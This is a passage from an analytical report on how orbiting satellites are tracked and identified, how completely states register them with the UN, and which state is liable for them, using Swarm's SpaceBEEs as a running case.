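Swarm's filing to the FCC contained more direct evidence, because the FCC's refusal had concerned the US military's Space Surveillance Network rather than LeoLabs. Swarm counted how often the military issued an updated orbit for each satellite between January and September 2018. The SpaceBEEs averaged 2.15 to 2.30 updates a day, and both 1U satellites averaged 2.12. Frequent updates can still be inaccurate, but these figures make it hard to argue that the network was struggling to track the satellites.

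The four satellites were about as easy to track as the 10 cm cubes the FCC had used as its standard. LeoLabs thought that the long antenna probably produced most of the echo. The reflectors that Swarm had offered in its application probably do not explain the result, because they work in the Ku band and LeoLabs' radars use much longer wavelengths. LeoLabs' test therefore does not resolve the FCC's doubts about the reflectors. It also covers only satellites whose antennas had opened. A satellite that failed before unfolding its antenna might be much harder to see, and it could not broadcast its position either.

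In 2020 the FCC adopted a rule that fits this evidence fairly well. Skinner (2021) of the Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit research organisation, explains that the FCC presumes a satellite in low orbit is trackable if its smallest dimension is at least 10 cm. Applicants with thinner satellites must describe how others will track them and cite earlier successful use of the method. This helps companies whose designs have already flown. A company with a new design faces more scrutiny before launch because it needs a flight to get that evidence.

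*Trackability and Detectability of PocketQube Satellites* (2019), a later LeoLabs study for Alba Orbital, covers four still smaller satellites built from 5 cm units. LeoLabs had given them no priority, and its radars detected them on 17% to 58% of attempted passes. The largest had a lower detection rate than two of the smaller ones. The smallest, a single 5 cm cube, was detected on 50% of attempted passes, but the US catalogue lists that object as Dove-4, a much larger Planet satellite. Alba Orbital believed the catalogue was wrong, and LeoLabs did not check. If the catalogue was right, the 50% rate is not evidence of how well the radars detect 5 cm cubes.

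### Why rideshares make identification harder

A mix-up like this can easily happen on a rideshare launch, where many of the satellites look alike. Ten tracked objects can be paired with ten names in 3,628,800 ways. The task is easier in practice because each firm identification rules out many of these pairings. Once trackers have identified three of the ten objects, 5,040 pairings remain.

Owners usually settle a match by contacting the satellite and seeing which orbit fits. But a ground antenna with a narrow beam has to point at the right object, and the owner may not know which that is. Kasandra O'Malia, an engineer whose company was supporting a US Coast Guard mission, told a conference that the first 24 hours after launch are critical, SpaceNews reported. If the satellite has a fault, its battery may run down while the owner is searching. A satellite that dies before anyone identifies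 it will probably stay unidentified. Skinner cites an estimate that 27% of the CubeSats launched since 2000, excluding commercial constellations, were dead on arrival or died soon afterwards.

The team behind CuPID, a CubeSat launched as a secondary payload, had to do this search. *On-orbit No-contact Anomaly Debug Procedure for the CuPID Cubesat* (2023) reports that the launch company sent its estimate of the orbit a day late. Other owners had not yet claimed their satellites, so CuPID could have been in any of six places. After about a week the team knew its orbit well, but the satellite did not respond to commands. The delay may have been unrelated to the failure, but it made the failure harder to diagnose.

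The best-known case is SSO-A, a SpaceX launch on 3 December 2018 that carried 64 satellites, including three approved ones from Swarm. Spaceflight, Swarm's former launch broker, had bought the whole rocket. The day after launch, Janssen (2018), a radio amateur, wrote that some of the objects were only one or two seconds apart. He suggested which tracks other amateurs should follow for five of the satellites and warned that the matches might change.

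Four months later, the US catalogue still listed 19 objects from the launch, nearly a third of the satellites, without names, as both The Verge and *The First Orbital Flight of the ELROI Optical Satellite License Plate* (2019) report. T.S. Kelso, who runs CelesTrak, had identified seven of the 19 by working with their owners, so perhaps nobody had identified the other 12. De Selding reports in *Spaceflight says all but 4 of 64 satellites from December launch* that the company said only four were "unaccounted for", though it agreed that 19 awaited identification. Both figures could be correct, because an owner may be in touch with a satellite that the catalogue still lists without a name.

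Several problems made the satellites hard to identify. The military and Kelso said Spaceflight's release device made it hard to predict where each satellite would be. The military had never worked with many of the owners, who came from 15 countries. One company, Audacy, had narrowed the search for its satellite to five candidates but still could not tell which was its own. The military also gives collision warnings priority over identification, and it relies on operators to help voluntarily. Diana McKissock, of the squadron that ran the catalogue, told The Verge that "if an operator doesn't want to support the identification process, they don't have to."

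The difficulty of identifying satellites after a launch depends less on how many there are than on how many owners they have and what those owners report. A Russian launch in July 2017 put up 73 objects, but 55 of them were satellites from the companies Planet and Spire, which used GPS to determine their own orbits and sent the results to the ground. An Electron rocket put up only 13 objects in December 2018, and five were still unidentified in April 2019.

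Catalogues still sometimes confuse satellites that were launched together. After SpaceX launched its Transporter-14 rideshare in June 2025, volunteers who record satellite signals soon noticed that the US catalogue had given the name TPA-1 to the wrong object. As a satellite passes overhead, the pitch of its radio signal drops, like the siren of a passing ambulance, and the pattern of the drop depends on the satellite's orbit. The volunteers compared the recorded drop with the one each candidate orbit would produce. In their forum thread, *Transporter-14 Rideshare*, they concluded that TPA-1 was object F, not object D, and that D was probably another satellite, RIDU-Sat 1.

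By late May 2026, according to the page *Spacecraft information* on In-The-Sky.org, a website that publishes satellite data, the name TPA-1 had apparently moved to object F, and object D had a placeholder name again. At least three objects from the launch still had no proper name after eleven months. One of them, "OBJECT BR", was dipping to 159 km, so it would probably burn up soon, perhaps before anyone identified it.

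Later launches produced similar problems, and even an owner's word did not always settle which tracked object was which satellite. The team behind two satellites launched on 28 November 2025 confirmed their identities daily by radio and e-mailed the US catalogue's operators, but wrote in *PHASMA Mission (PHASMA-LAMARR & PHASMA-DIRAC)* that this had not been enough to change the names. After a rideshare in March 2026, volunteers in *Transporter-16 Rideshare* found three tracks that fitted one satellite, SAL-E. The volunteers preferred one track and the satellite's team preferred another. A week after the next such launch, on 7 July 2026, the company Apolink had heard nothing from its satellite and asked the volunteers in *Transporter-17 Rideshare* to listen for it. On 21 July, a volunteer linked a satellite from that launch to a catalogue number in *Suggested Edit for Satellite* (fredy, 2026),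 but could only call it "Unknown 2 T17", with no owner or country.

### Reflectors, beacons, lights and shared data

The cheapest remedy is to push the satellites forward or backward along their path when releasing them. Skinner explains that a satellite pushed forward enters a slightly higher orbit and falls behind, while one pushed backward drops lower and pulls ahead, so the group stretches into a line. Satellites pushed sideways or upwards bunch together again after every orbit. Waiting an orbit or two between releases also gives trackers more time.

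Sharing data also costs little. Launch companies can publish the order in which they plan to release satellites, and owners can report positions from GPS receivers on board. After the SSO-A launch, Spaceflight told SpaceNews that it was looking for ways to "strongly encourage" its customers to cooperate with the military. But a satellite that fails on arrival cannot report its position unless its GPS receiver has its own power and radio. NearSpace Launch sells such a device, the Black Box, which sends its position through a commercial satellite network. One flew in January 2021 and returned GPS positions. The list price that year was $13,500, which is a lot for a student project, and in the United States the owner also needs a radio licence for the device.

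Identification lights blink in a coded pattern that a telescope can read. Los Alamos National Laboratory developed one called ELROI, and the prototype flew on NMTSat, one of the five satellites from the Electron launch that trackers could not tell apart. A March 2021 trial of a different light was inconclusive because the only telescope assigned to it had a long spell of bad weather. ELROI later succeeded, definitely identifying two CubeSats in 2024 and 2025. All the lights flown so far have drawn power from the host satellite, so they fail if it does. They are also too faint to find by searching the sky, so trackers must already have an orbit. This limitation is tolerable on a rideshare, where trackers often have the orbits but don't know which satellite is in each one.

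Radio tags on satellites send a signal when a radar on the right frequency illuminates them. The CUBIT tag, from the research institute SRI International, worked on flights in 2017 and 2020. Its battery lasts 30 days, long enough to cover the period when satellites are hardest to tell apart, but reading it took a 30 m antenna and an array of smaller ones. Small mirrors that return laser light need no power. Ground crews can tell satellites apart if each carries a different number of mirrors, although a CubeSat has room for only a few.

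The reflectors on Swarm's first satellites were Van Atta arrays, sets of paired antennas that send a radar beam back to its source. Swarm (2020) announced that the satellites had larger radar cross-sections than other CubeSats, but did not separate the effect of the arrays from the antenna's. NASA notes that nobody has published flight results for a similar array, that two satellites with identical arrays look the same, and that the US network cannot process the data. The FCC's scepticism about this method seems to have been justified.

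All these devices depend on the owner wanting the satellite to be found. They could clear up most unintentional confusion on rideshare launches, but an owner with something to hide would leave them off, and the United States has no way to make foreign owners install them.

### Kosmos 2499 and the independent observers

When an owner does not disclose a satellite, trackers have to rely on how the object behaves. On 23 May 2014 a Russian rocket carried three military communications satellites into orbit. US trackers found a further object, now known as Kosmos 2499, and listed it as debris under the designation 2014-28E. Over the following months it manoeuvred repeatedly, which debris cannot do, and in November it approached the spent upper stage of the rocket that had launched it.

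Amateur trackers and independent analysts in Russia and the West followed these manoeuvres and drew public attention to them. The US military had detected the object first, and the trackers and analysts relied on its published orbits for much of their work. Their own contribution was to compare successive orbits and show that the changes were too large and too purposeful to be caused by drag, a calculation anyone could repeat. They could not establish what the satellite was for, because an object approaching a rocket stage to practise inspection, repair or attack would follow much the same orbits. Some commentators suspected an anti-satellite weapon test, while the head of Russia's space agency said that the satellite's purpose was peaceful.

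The satellite's manoeuvres revealed that it was not debris. If it had not manoeuvred, the "debris" label might well have lasted, much as the former analyst's guess about Korsat-1 could have stood if nobody had corrected it.

Some independent observers now photograph objects in orbit instead of tracking them as points of light. HEO Robotics, an Australian company, inspects objects using cameras on satellites already in orbit. SpaceNews reported that HEO had examined ten unidentified objects and concluded that one, "Object K", was uncontrolled and in an orbit its makers had not intended, and was apparently part of a Chinese rocket. Space-Track still listed all ten as unidentified. The US military sometimes knows what such an object is and does not disclose it, so a missing name in the public catalogue does not prove that the military has failed to identify the object.

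### How complete the catalogue is

The military tracks many more objects than it publishes. Aviation Week reported that McDowell counted 32,214 catalogued objects in Earth orbit or beyond at the end of 2025, while NASA says the military tracks more than 50,000. The two figures are from slightly different dates, but analyst objects probably account for most of the difference. Most of these are presumably debris, though a payload can look like debris at first, as Korsat-1 did.

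*Enhanced detection and identification of satellites using an all-sky multi-frequency survey* (2024) used prototype stations of SKA-Low, a radio telescope under construction in Western Australia, to detect satellites and compare them with the orbits in the public Space-Track catalogue. One signal seemed to come from a spent Pegasus rocket stage, which should not transmit. Amateur records suggested that the source was a small satellite, OXP-1, so the catalogue probably listed the object under the wrong name.

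The astronomers also recorded at least ten passes that moved at the speed of satellites in low orbit and matched nothing on the list. The US military may still know of these objects, because the public list leaves out the orbits of some military satellites, and an outdated orbit could also prevent a match. The Space Review's *Another technique to identify “unknown” satellites* reports that the French CERES satellites are among those whose orbits are left out. Some of the passes may also be of the same object. The survey was not looking for secret satellites and used an instrument built for astronomy.

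## What states register with the United Nations and what they leave out

Trackers can catalogue an object that no government has accepted as its own. The UN Register records that acceptance, but it has become less complete. States left out about 2% of the satellites launched between 1976 and 1986, and by early 2026 about 15% of all satellites ever launched were missing. Trackers know most of the missing satellites well, but it is usually unclear which state is responsible for them.

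### From a voluntary list to a treaty

In December 1961 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 1721 B, which called on states to report their launches "promptly" but did not specify what information to include. The United States reported 72 objects in March 1962, and the Soviet Union followed the same month. The first US report gave each object's designation, launch date, rocket, basic orbit and general purpose. According to *Real-Time Challenges for the Registration Regime*, by Exarchou, Vastaroucha and colleagues, these early reports set the pattern for the later treaty.

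That treaty, the Registration Convention, turned the request into a duty for the states that joined it. It also loosened the timing from the resolution's "promptly" to "as soon as practicable". States can still report under the resolution, and UNOOSA's *Notifications from States & Organizations* (2026) lists such a report from Croatia. Jakhu, Jasani and McDowell (2018), in *Critical issues related to registration of space objects*, argue that reporting under the resolution has become customary law, which would bind every spacefaring state. But a practice becomes customary law only if states follow it because they believe they are legally obliged to, which is hard to prove.

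In 2007 the General Assembly tried to improve registration without amending the treaty. In resolution 62/101, it asked states involved in a launch to agree beforehand which of them would register each satellite. It also asked states to report changes of ownership and to encourage launch companies to tell satellite owners which government to approach about registration. It asked UNOOSA to supply a standard form. These recommendations are not binding.

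### How a satellite gets onto the Register

A company has to register its satellite with the UN through its government. In the United States, as Masson-Zwaan and colleagues explain, the Defense Department, NASA and the Department of Transportation each send details of the launches they oversee to the State Department. The State Department merges these details into one list and sends it to UNOOSA as a diplomatic note.

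Some authorities have set their own deadlines. Russian operators must submit their details within five days of launch, and China allows 60 days between entering an object in its national registry and notifying the UN. The European Space Agency, which keeps its own registry, gives itself a month from launch.

States are supposed to set up a national registry before they send the UN details of their satellites, but often they have done so later or not at all. Jakhu and colleagues found that by early 2017, 45 states had sent the UN details of satellites under the Convention, but only 33 had told it they had a national registry.

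States have filed wrong or misleading entries for each of the five items that Article IV of the Convention requires. The examples below come from Jakhu and colleagues and from *Complications*, a page on McDowell's website.

| Required item | A wrong or misleading entry |
|---|---|
| Launching State or States | France and Germany both registered the two Symphonie satellites, although only one state may register an object |
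| Designator or registration number | The United States registered an empty rocket stage under the name of a payload, Celestis 4, that never flew |
| Date and place of launch | China registered a satellite from a launch in November 1974 that failed to reach space |
| Basic orbit | The United States gave the military satellite USA 197 an orbit it had occupied only briefly, while still attached to its rocket |
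| General function | The United States described a photographic reconnaissance satellite in words that suggest weather or communications |

The last entry, for a satellite launched on 28 August 2013, gives its function as "practical applications and uses of space technology such as weather or communications". Jakhu and colleagues call the US formula a "bare-faced prevarication", though it isn't strictly false, since "such as" allows for almost any other use. The Soviet Union described its military satellites as investigating "the upper atmosphere and outer space". Russia now says only that such satellites serve its Ministry of Defence, and China registered the military satellite Yaogan 19 as "remote sensing". France was more open and registered its Elisa satellites as listening satellites.

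Article IV does not require states to report a satellite's mass, power or equipment, so a state could register a satellite correctly without mentioning most of what it carries.

### What the Convention does not provide

Perek wrote in *The 1976 Registration Convention* (1998) that without a fixed deadline, states reported "as soon as convenient". They can report quickly when they choose to. When the Soviet satellite Kosmos 1402 came down on 7 February 1983, Soviet diplomats told the UN the same day. States that register a satellite usually do so within one to two years, but Jakhu and colleagues counted about 140 satellites whose registration took ten years or more. The United States took 24 years to register a secret military satellite, USA 72, and then left out its orbit.

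Some of the delay occurs at the UN. The United States sent one list on 7 January 2025, and the UN document containing it, *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects* (2025), is dated 17 June. The UN document for a later US list, sent on 4 August, is dated only ten days later, but UNOOSA still described that submission as "being processed" in February 2026. Of the 20 submissions UNOOSA was processing in July 2025, five were still on its list seven months later.

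The Convention does not require anyone to check entries. North Korea launched a satellite in December 2012 and registered it six weeks later, faster than many states do. It listed the satellite's purpose as surveying crops, forests and natural disasters. As far as Jakhu and colleagues could tell, the UN recorded this without inquiry, although the launch arguably violated two Security Council resolutions. They think the UN was right to register the satellite, since it was in orbit and registration does not make a launch legal. States also leave entries out of date. China registered the weather satellite that it destroyed in a 2007 weapons test, but Jakhu and colleagues found no notice from China that the satellite had left orbit.

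A state that fails to register a satellite faces no penalty under the Convention. Ospina (2000), in *Revisiting the Registration Convention*, compared satellites with cars, which authorities can impound if they are unregistered. Nobody can impound a satellite in orbit, but she suggested a court might seize the income from its services.

States could have changed this in 1986, when the treaty was due for review ten years after entering into force. According to Perek, some proposed improvements, but the prevailing view was to leave the text alone. The General Assembly instead urged more states to join.

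### How much states have registered

On 23 February 2026, UNOOSA reported that about 85% of all satellites, probes and other spacecraft had been registered. The table compares this figure with earlier counts by Perek, Jakhu and colleagues, McDowell, and Masson-Zwaan and colleagues, and with those in *Registration of Satellites with the United Nations*.

| Launches covered | Objects | Registered | Share | Source |
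|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1976 to October 1986 | 1,474 | 1,438 | 97.6% | Perek, from a UN report of 1987 |
| November 1986 to December 1996 | 1,297 | 1,225 | 94.5% | Perek |
| 1957 to 2014 | 7,113 | 6,728 | 94.6% | Jakhu and colleagues, July 2017 |
| 1957 to 2016 | 7,575 | 7,106 | 93.8% | McDowell, December 2017 |
| 1957 to June 2024 | about 18,500 | about 16,500 | about 90% | Masson-Zwaan and colleagues |
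| 1957 to July 2025 | not stated | not stated | about 88% | UNOOSA |
| 1957 to February 2026 | not stated | not stated | about 85% | UNOOSA |

These figures are not strictly comparable, because the first two each cover about a decade of launches, while the rest go back to the first satellite. The rest therefore include thousands of old, registered satellites, which make any recent decline look smaller. Subtracting the totals for launches up to 2016 from those of June 2024 leaves about 9,400 registered objects out of 10,900, or roughly 86%. This estimate mixes two sets of definitions and includes some late registrations of older satellites.

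Definitions of a satellite also differ. Perek counted functional objects, and UNOOSA's total includes landers and parts of space stations. In *Complications*, McDowell treats 52 of about 6,500 satellites as special cases, including burial packages attached to rocket stages. Including or excluding all 52 would change the registration rate by less than one percentage point, so such differences probably explain little of the fall from 97.6% to 85%.

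Late registration distorts the figures much more. Exarchou and colleagues found in 2018 that states had registered or were registering only 19% of the 209 objects launched so far that year. The United States had launched 43% of those objects and had registered no launches since June 2017. Such figures can change within months. Jakhu and colleagues found that in July 2017 the UN's public pages showed registrations for 15% of the 221 payloads launched in 2016. By December, UNOOSA had added a batch of US, Russian and Chinese data, and only 60 of the 2016 payloads were missing, a registration rate of around 73%.

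The same delay also lowers the Register's completeness more when launches are increasing. The payloads launched in 2016 made up about 3% of all those launched up to then. In 2025, rockets put 4,198 working satellites into orbit, according to GS Times' *Indian Space Situational Awareness Report 2025 (ISSAR-2025)* (2026), a summary of a report by India's space agency. That is somewhat under a fifth of all payloads launched up to then. If states had registered every satellite one year late, the Register would have been 97% complete at the end of 2016 but a little over 80% complete at the end of 2025. The recent fall could therefore come largely from delay, even if the share of satellites that states never register has not increased.

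The backlog of unregistered objects is growing. UNOOSA (2026) reported that it registered a record 2,636 objects in 2025, about 1,560 fewer than the number of working satellites launched that year. The entire backlog in June 2024 was about 2,000 objects. The 2025 shortfall may be larger than 1,560, because some states also register rocket stages and some of the registrations were probably for earlier launches.

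### Why satellites go unregistered

Jakhu and colleagues tried to work out why each missing payload was absent from the UN's documents, which they compared with a list McDowell had assembled from the US catalogue, published information and astronomical observations. Their published table covers launches up to 2014. An updated version, *Unregistered Satellites*, covers launches up to 2016 and sorts all 469 missing payloads by suspected reason.

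| Suspected reason | Payloads | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooked | 140 | 30% | 21 payloads from US launches in September and December 2013 |
| Judged out of scope | 87 | 19% | 43 instrument packages and small satellites not regarded as full payloads |
| Disputed or confused between states | 76 | 16% | 42 satellites of Intelsat and Inmarsat, once intergovernmental organisations |
| State not taking part | 66 | 14% | 45 satellites of states that had registered none |
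| State behind with its reports | 63 | 13% | 21 Chinese satellites |
| Deliberately omitted | 20 | 4% | Six Soviet planetary probes stranded in Earth orbit |
| No known reason | 17 | 4% | Seven Italian satellites |

Mistakes and late paperwork account for 203 of the 469 payloads. Eleven Soviet satellites from July and August 1970 are missing, probably because one document was never sent or was lost. The European Space Agency forgot to register any of its launches from 2011 and 2012. In 2014 it introduced the policy with the one-month deadline.

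Rideshare launches have created a newer kind of mistake. The United States appears to compile its UN reports from the military's tracking catalogue, so it misses satellites that trackers have yet to identify. For this reason it left out five of the 11 US payloads on the Electron rocket launched in December 2018, although nobody doubted that they were American and in orbit. The Convention requires a state to report what it has launched, whether or not anyone can match each satellite to a track.

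The category "out of scope" includes 32 early US satellites that had fallen back to Earth before the 1961 resolution. It is less clear whether the 43 small packages need entries. The Convention says that a "space object" includes its component parts, but not which parts need their own entry. States have registered most of the pressurised modules of the International Space Station but left out most of its trusses. McDowell counts a German instrument package attached to an otherwise inert Russian rocket stage as a missing payload. He did not count a similar package on a stage that also carried a registered satellite, because he found it hard to distinguish from a satellite carrying experiments from several countries. A hosted payload, which is one owner's equipment on another's satellite, may therefore never get an entry, even if both owners are open about it.

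The 20 deliberate omissions amount to about one in 380 of all payloads launched up to 2016, but there may be others. McDowell calls the reasons "suspected", and an outsider can't easily distinguish a forgotten military satellite from a concealed one. The table marks four missing US military satellites as omitted "in error?". It counts only missing entries, so it leaves out any spy satellite registered with a misleading function. The study also could not include a satellite that no catalogue, publication or observer had recorded.

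### Deliberate omissions

The six Soviet probes show that leaving a satellite off the UN's list can cause more alarm than reporting it. The Soviet Union had meant to send them to other planets, but they got stuck in Earth orbit and it did not acknowledge them. Around the time of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the United States discovered several unannounced Soviet satellites in low orbit and wondered whether they were nuclear weapons. They turned out to be failed probes. The United States had detected them without help from the list, but it lacked a believable account of what they were for.

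The United States has falsely listed a series of its own secret satellites as debris in its catalogue, although observers have seen them manoeuvre. By December 2017 it had registered four of them with the United Nations, also as debris, and had left two unregistered. Unlike in the case of Russia's Kosmos 2499, the United States both owned the satellites and compiled the catalogue, and Jakhu and colleagues consider the label deliberate.

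A more recent case involves the X-37B, an uncrewed US military spaceplane whose fifth mission lasted 780 days, from September 2017 to October 2019. The Air Force said before launch that the mission would carry small satellites, and after the landing an official said it had provided "a ride for small satellites". Secure World Foundation's *SWF Releases Updated Fact Sheet on the X-37B Program* (2020) refers to the satellites' "secret deployment" and to the failure to register them with the UN. A later fact sheet from the foundation puts their number at three. The US military added the satellites to its public catalogue only after the spaceplane had landed and they had fallen out of orbit, and it never announced when they were released.

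Seradata's *Was the X-37B/OTV mission 5 illegal under international law?* called this, if true, an "apparently unprecedented violation" of the Convention. That seems too strong, given the two unregistered spacecraft that the United States had already passed off as debris. This case differed in that confirmed satellites were missing from both the public catalogue and the Register while in orbit.

It is also unclear whether the spaceplane released them. The analyst Robert Christy, quoted by the space journalist Leonard David, thinks they more likely came from the Falcon 9 rocket that launched the spaceplane, though he acknowledges that others disagree. If Christy is right, they were ordinary rideshare satellites, but the United States still left them out of both records.

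The spaceplane itself was harder to hide than the small satellites, which are fainter. The Secure World Foundation wrote that the date of their release was still unknown. The US military withheld the spaceplane's orbit during its third mission, which began in December 2012, but amateurs worked it out. The website Orbital Focus lists their results, starting with an estimate based on sightings from Cape Town soon after launch.

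### Known satellites that no state has registered

The X-37B's satellites are unusual because they were missing from the public catalogue as well as the UN register. An unregistered satellite usually has a catalogue number, a name and a known owner. Jakhu and colleagues set aside satellites launched in 2014, which states might have been slow to report. They could name a probable launching State, based on ownership, for each of the 326 older unregistered satellites. Of these, 114 belonged to the United States, 34 to China and 27 to Russia or the Soviet Union. UNOOSA's Online Index marks unregistered satellites in a different colour from registered ones.

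If no state has registered a satellite, none has clearly accepted it as its own or claimed jurisdiction and control over it. Perek thought the Register's value lay in states' acknowledgement of responsibility, and "neither in listing space objects, nor in their identification". A launching State is liable for damage whether or not it has registered the satellite, but a victim may first have to establish which states were launching States.

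Iridium 33, a US communications satellite that collided with a dead Russian satellite in 2009, was still unregistered in December 2017, although trackers knew exactly what it was. *Unregistered Satellites* attributes the omission to an error after the United States launched the satellite on a foreign rocket.

The United States publishes the main catalogue, which is likely to list foreign satellites missing from the Register. The catalogue is a weaker safeguard against omissions by the United States itself, which may leave a secret satellite out of both the Register and the catalogue. Other states with radars may well detect that satellite, but they do not have to publish what they find.

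### Proposals for reform

Ospina argued that states should register satellites before launch, since they already hold most of the details, having to file similar ones with the ITU years earlier. But a satellite may not reach its planned orbit. Swarm's first satellites ended up about 80 km lower than planned, and some rockets fail. Masson-Zwaan and colleagues add that CubeSat owners may need weeks or months to learn which object is theirs. These problems concern the orbit, so a state could still report the owner and purpose before launch and the orbit later. For its internal registry, the European Space Agency already has project managers give notice six months before launch and again once the satellite is in orbit.

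Better administration would probably add the most entries. Jakhu and colleagues want UNOOSA to alert states to missing satellites and to take suggestions from experts and the public. UNOOSA's *The Registration Project* describes plans for a guide to good practice and a digital Register. The guide came out in 2025, but in February 2026 the Online Index was unavailable because of changes to UNOOSA's website. These measures could help with satellites that states overlook or register late, though Masson-Zwaan and colleagues warn that asking for more information about each satellite would add to the delays.

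Large constellations produce many entries, but Masson-Zwaan and colleagues reject registering each constellation as a single system, because a claim for damage concerns one particular satellite. A UN working group has noted simpler measures that states already use, such as sending reports more often and as spreadsheets.

For satellites that go unregistered because several states could register them, EJIL Blog's *Lost in Space?* proposes that the state providing the launch should register the satellite unless another launching State agrees to do so. It concedes that an amendment to the Convention would bind only the states that accepted it, and that states providing launches would have little reason to accept. It therefore prefers a General Assembly recommendation like that of 2007, which would be easier to adopt but which states could easily ignore.

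Jakhu and colleagues also propose an international system to verify reports, in which states would pool data from radars, telescopes and civilian weather satellites, whose infrared sensors might detect a rocket's exhaust. A shared data centre would help to expose states that had not reported a launch. Jakhu and colleagues think observations would be needed every few minutes, but a single geostationary weather satellite takes an image only about every 15 minutes, so several states would have to cooperate. The system would reduce the world's dependence on the US catalogue, but it would mainly detect launches, nearly all of which states already learn of, and could not identify each satellite's purpose.

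Masson-Zwaan and colleagues suggest making market access depend on registration. A country could refuse to let a foreign satellite company serve its customers until a launching State had registered the satellites. The company would then have a commercial reason to press its government to register them, much as Swarm needed the FCC's approval to do business in the United States. This would have little effect on states that deliberately leave military satellites unregistered, because those satellites do not depend on foreign customers.

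## Which state is responsible for a satellite

Space law uses separate tests to decide which state is liable for damage caused by a satellite, which has jurisdiction over it and which must supervise its operator, so these can be different states. In Swarm's case, the United States refused to authorize the satellites and later registered them, but India was the state most clearly liable for any damage they caused.

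### The treaty tests

The United Nations' *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), or Liability Convention, makes launching States pay for damage their space objects cause. A launching State is one that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch, even if the launch fails. One object can therefore have several launching States.

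A launching State is absolutely liable for damage its satellite causes on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, so the victim does not have to prove fault. If the satellite damages another state's satellite in space, the launching State is liable only if it, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault. When several states launch an object together, the victim can claim the whole sum from any one of them, and the state that pays can then ask the others to contribute. The Convention treats a state that provides the territory or facility as a participant in the launch, so it cannot avoid liability by arguing that it only rented out a launch pad.

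The State of registry has jurisdiction over a satellite. Under the United Nations' *Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, only a launching State can be the State of registry, and if there are several, they must "jointly determine" which of them will register the object. The other launching States remain liable for damage it causes.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires a state to authorize and supervise private operators' space activities when they count as its "national activities." Masson-Zwaan and colleagues point out that the term is undefined and not directly linked to the launching State or the State of registry. In practice, a state usually supervises companies under its own jurisdiction, wherever they launch. The UK Space Agency's *UK Registry of Space Objects* (2021) describes a supplementary registry for satellites that Britain has licensed but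 for which it does not count as the launching State, for example because another state has agreed to register them.

### Swarm's satellites under the rules

Wagner (2018), in *BEEs in Space*, reports that Swarm, a US company, used a US broker, Spaceflight, which bought the launch from the commercial arm of India's state space agency, ISRO.

| Test | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Launched the object | Yes, through ISRO | No |
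| Procured the launch | No | Only if a private purchase counts |
| Provided the territory | Yes | No |
| Provided the facility | Yes | No |
| Had to authorize and supervise Swarm | Arguable | Yes |
| Registered the satellites | Apparently not | Yes |

If a piece of a SpaceBEE had injured somebody in a third country, India would have been liable without proof of fault. It could have asked the United States to contribute only if the United States was also a launching State. Satellites weighing 300 g were more likely to cause damage by colliding with something in orbit, and the claimant would then have had to prove fault. Swarm's decision to ignore the FCC would have been strong evidence of fault by a US company, but it is unclear whether India would have been responsible for that fault. The question became moot when the satellites fell out of orbit between August and December 2022 (McDowell,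 *PSLV Rideshare 11*).

The four satellites are now in the UN Register, though Wagner found them missing from it in December 2018. On 31 January 2019, six weeks after the FCC published its settlement with Swarm, the United States sent the United Nations a list of objects launched between October 2017 and August 2018. The list included Spacebee-1 to Spacebee-4, under the designations 2018-004AE to 2018-004AH. The UN entered them on 5 March 2019, nearly 14 months after launch, which is an ordinary delay. The entries describe the satellites' function with the usual US formula about "weather or communications". They do not mention that the licence was refused, and the Registration Convention does not require them to.

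In its covering note, the United States wrote that it was "not necessarily a launching State" for each object it registered, and described this as its long-standing practice. But under the Convention, only a launching State can be a State of registry. The United States therefore registered the satellites while leaving itself room to deny liability for them. Its list also has no column for launching States, the first item the Convention requires. The only reference to India in the SpaceBEE entries is the launch-site code "SRI", presumably for the spaceport at Sriharikota.

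India sent its own list for 2018 two months later. The United Nations summary of that list mentions Indian satellites and rocket missions but no foreign satellites, so India probably left the SpaceBEEs for the United States to list.

Wagner asks, but does not answer, whether India was also an "appropriate" state under Article VI, with a duty to check that the satellites had an FCC licence. The encyclopedia article *Outer Space Liability for Damages* accepts that more than one state can be "appropriate" for a single private activity, so India could qualify alongside the United States. Wagner also asks whether the US duty of supervision continued after the FCC refused a licence, so that the United States should have made sure the satellites stayed on the ground. It probably did, since a duty to supervise would achieve little if it ended whenever a regulator refused a licence.

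### Whether a private purchase makes a launching State

The United States was a launching State of the SpaceBEEs only if a private company's purchase of a launch counts as procurement by its home state. Neither Convention defines "procure", and EJIL Blog calls the law on this point unsettled.

The paper favours the broad reading, under which the purchase counts. It relies on Article VI, which makes states responsible for private activities in space as well as their own. It argues that if a state must answer for what its companies do in space, it must also answer for the launches they buy.

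The rules are weakest in linking a state's responsibility for a satellite to its liability for damage. Wagner explains that under the general law of state responsibility, a state answers for private conduct only if it has a close enough link to those involved. Article VI is wider than that, but it concerns supervision, and liability for damage falls under a different article with a different test. A government could therefore accept that it must supervise a company and still deny that it procured the company's launch.

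Governments disagree on whether they are launching States for satellites launched abroad. The Bulgarian government's national register (2026) has nine entries since 2017 and lists the United States under "other launching State(s)" for nearly all of them. The word "other" implies that Bulgaria considers itself a launching State too, although the launches took place abroad. Britain told the UN that it was neither the launching State nor the State of registry for the satellites of Inmarsat, which had its headquarters in London. McDowell writes in *Complications* that Britain "obviously should be".

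The disagreement matters because states that provide launches often leave registration to the customer's government. France acknowledged to the United Nations that it is a launching State and that it arranges launches for foreign companies. But it said its practice is to register its national satellites and the rocket parts launched from its territory. If the customer's government denies being a launching State, a foreign satellite launched from French territory may go unregistered.

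Masson-Zwaan and colleagues report that a Chinese company launching a foreign-owned satellite must enter it in China's national registry. China has registered Nigeria's NigComSat, for example. This rule gives the satellite a state of registry, but it also gives jurisdiction to a state that may have no part in running the satellite.

### Satellites sold in orbit

The Dutch company New Skies Satellites ordered two communications satellites, NSS-7 and NSS-6, from the US manufacturer Lockheed Martin. The French company Arianespace launched them from French territory in April and December 2002. New Skies became their owner only after the satellites had reached orbit.

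UNOOSA marked both satellites "for Netherlands" in its Online Index. The Dutch government objected in the United Nations' *Note verbale dated 29 July 2003 from the Permanent Mission* (2003). It denied being the launching State or the State of registry, because people outside its jurisdiction had launched the satellites and positioned them in orbit. It concluded that it had no duty to report them under the Registration Convention. But it accepted international responsibility for their operation under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty and claimed jurisdiction and control over them under Article VIII.

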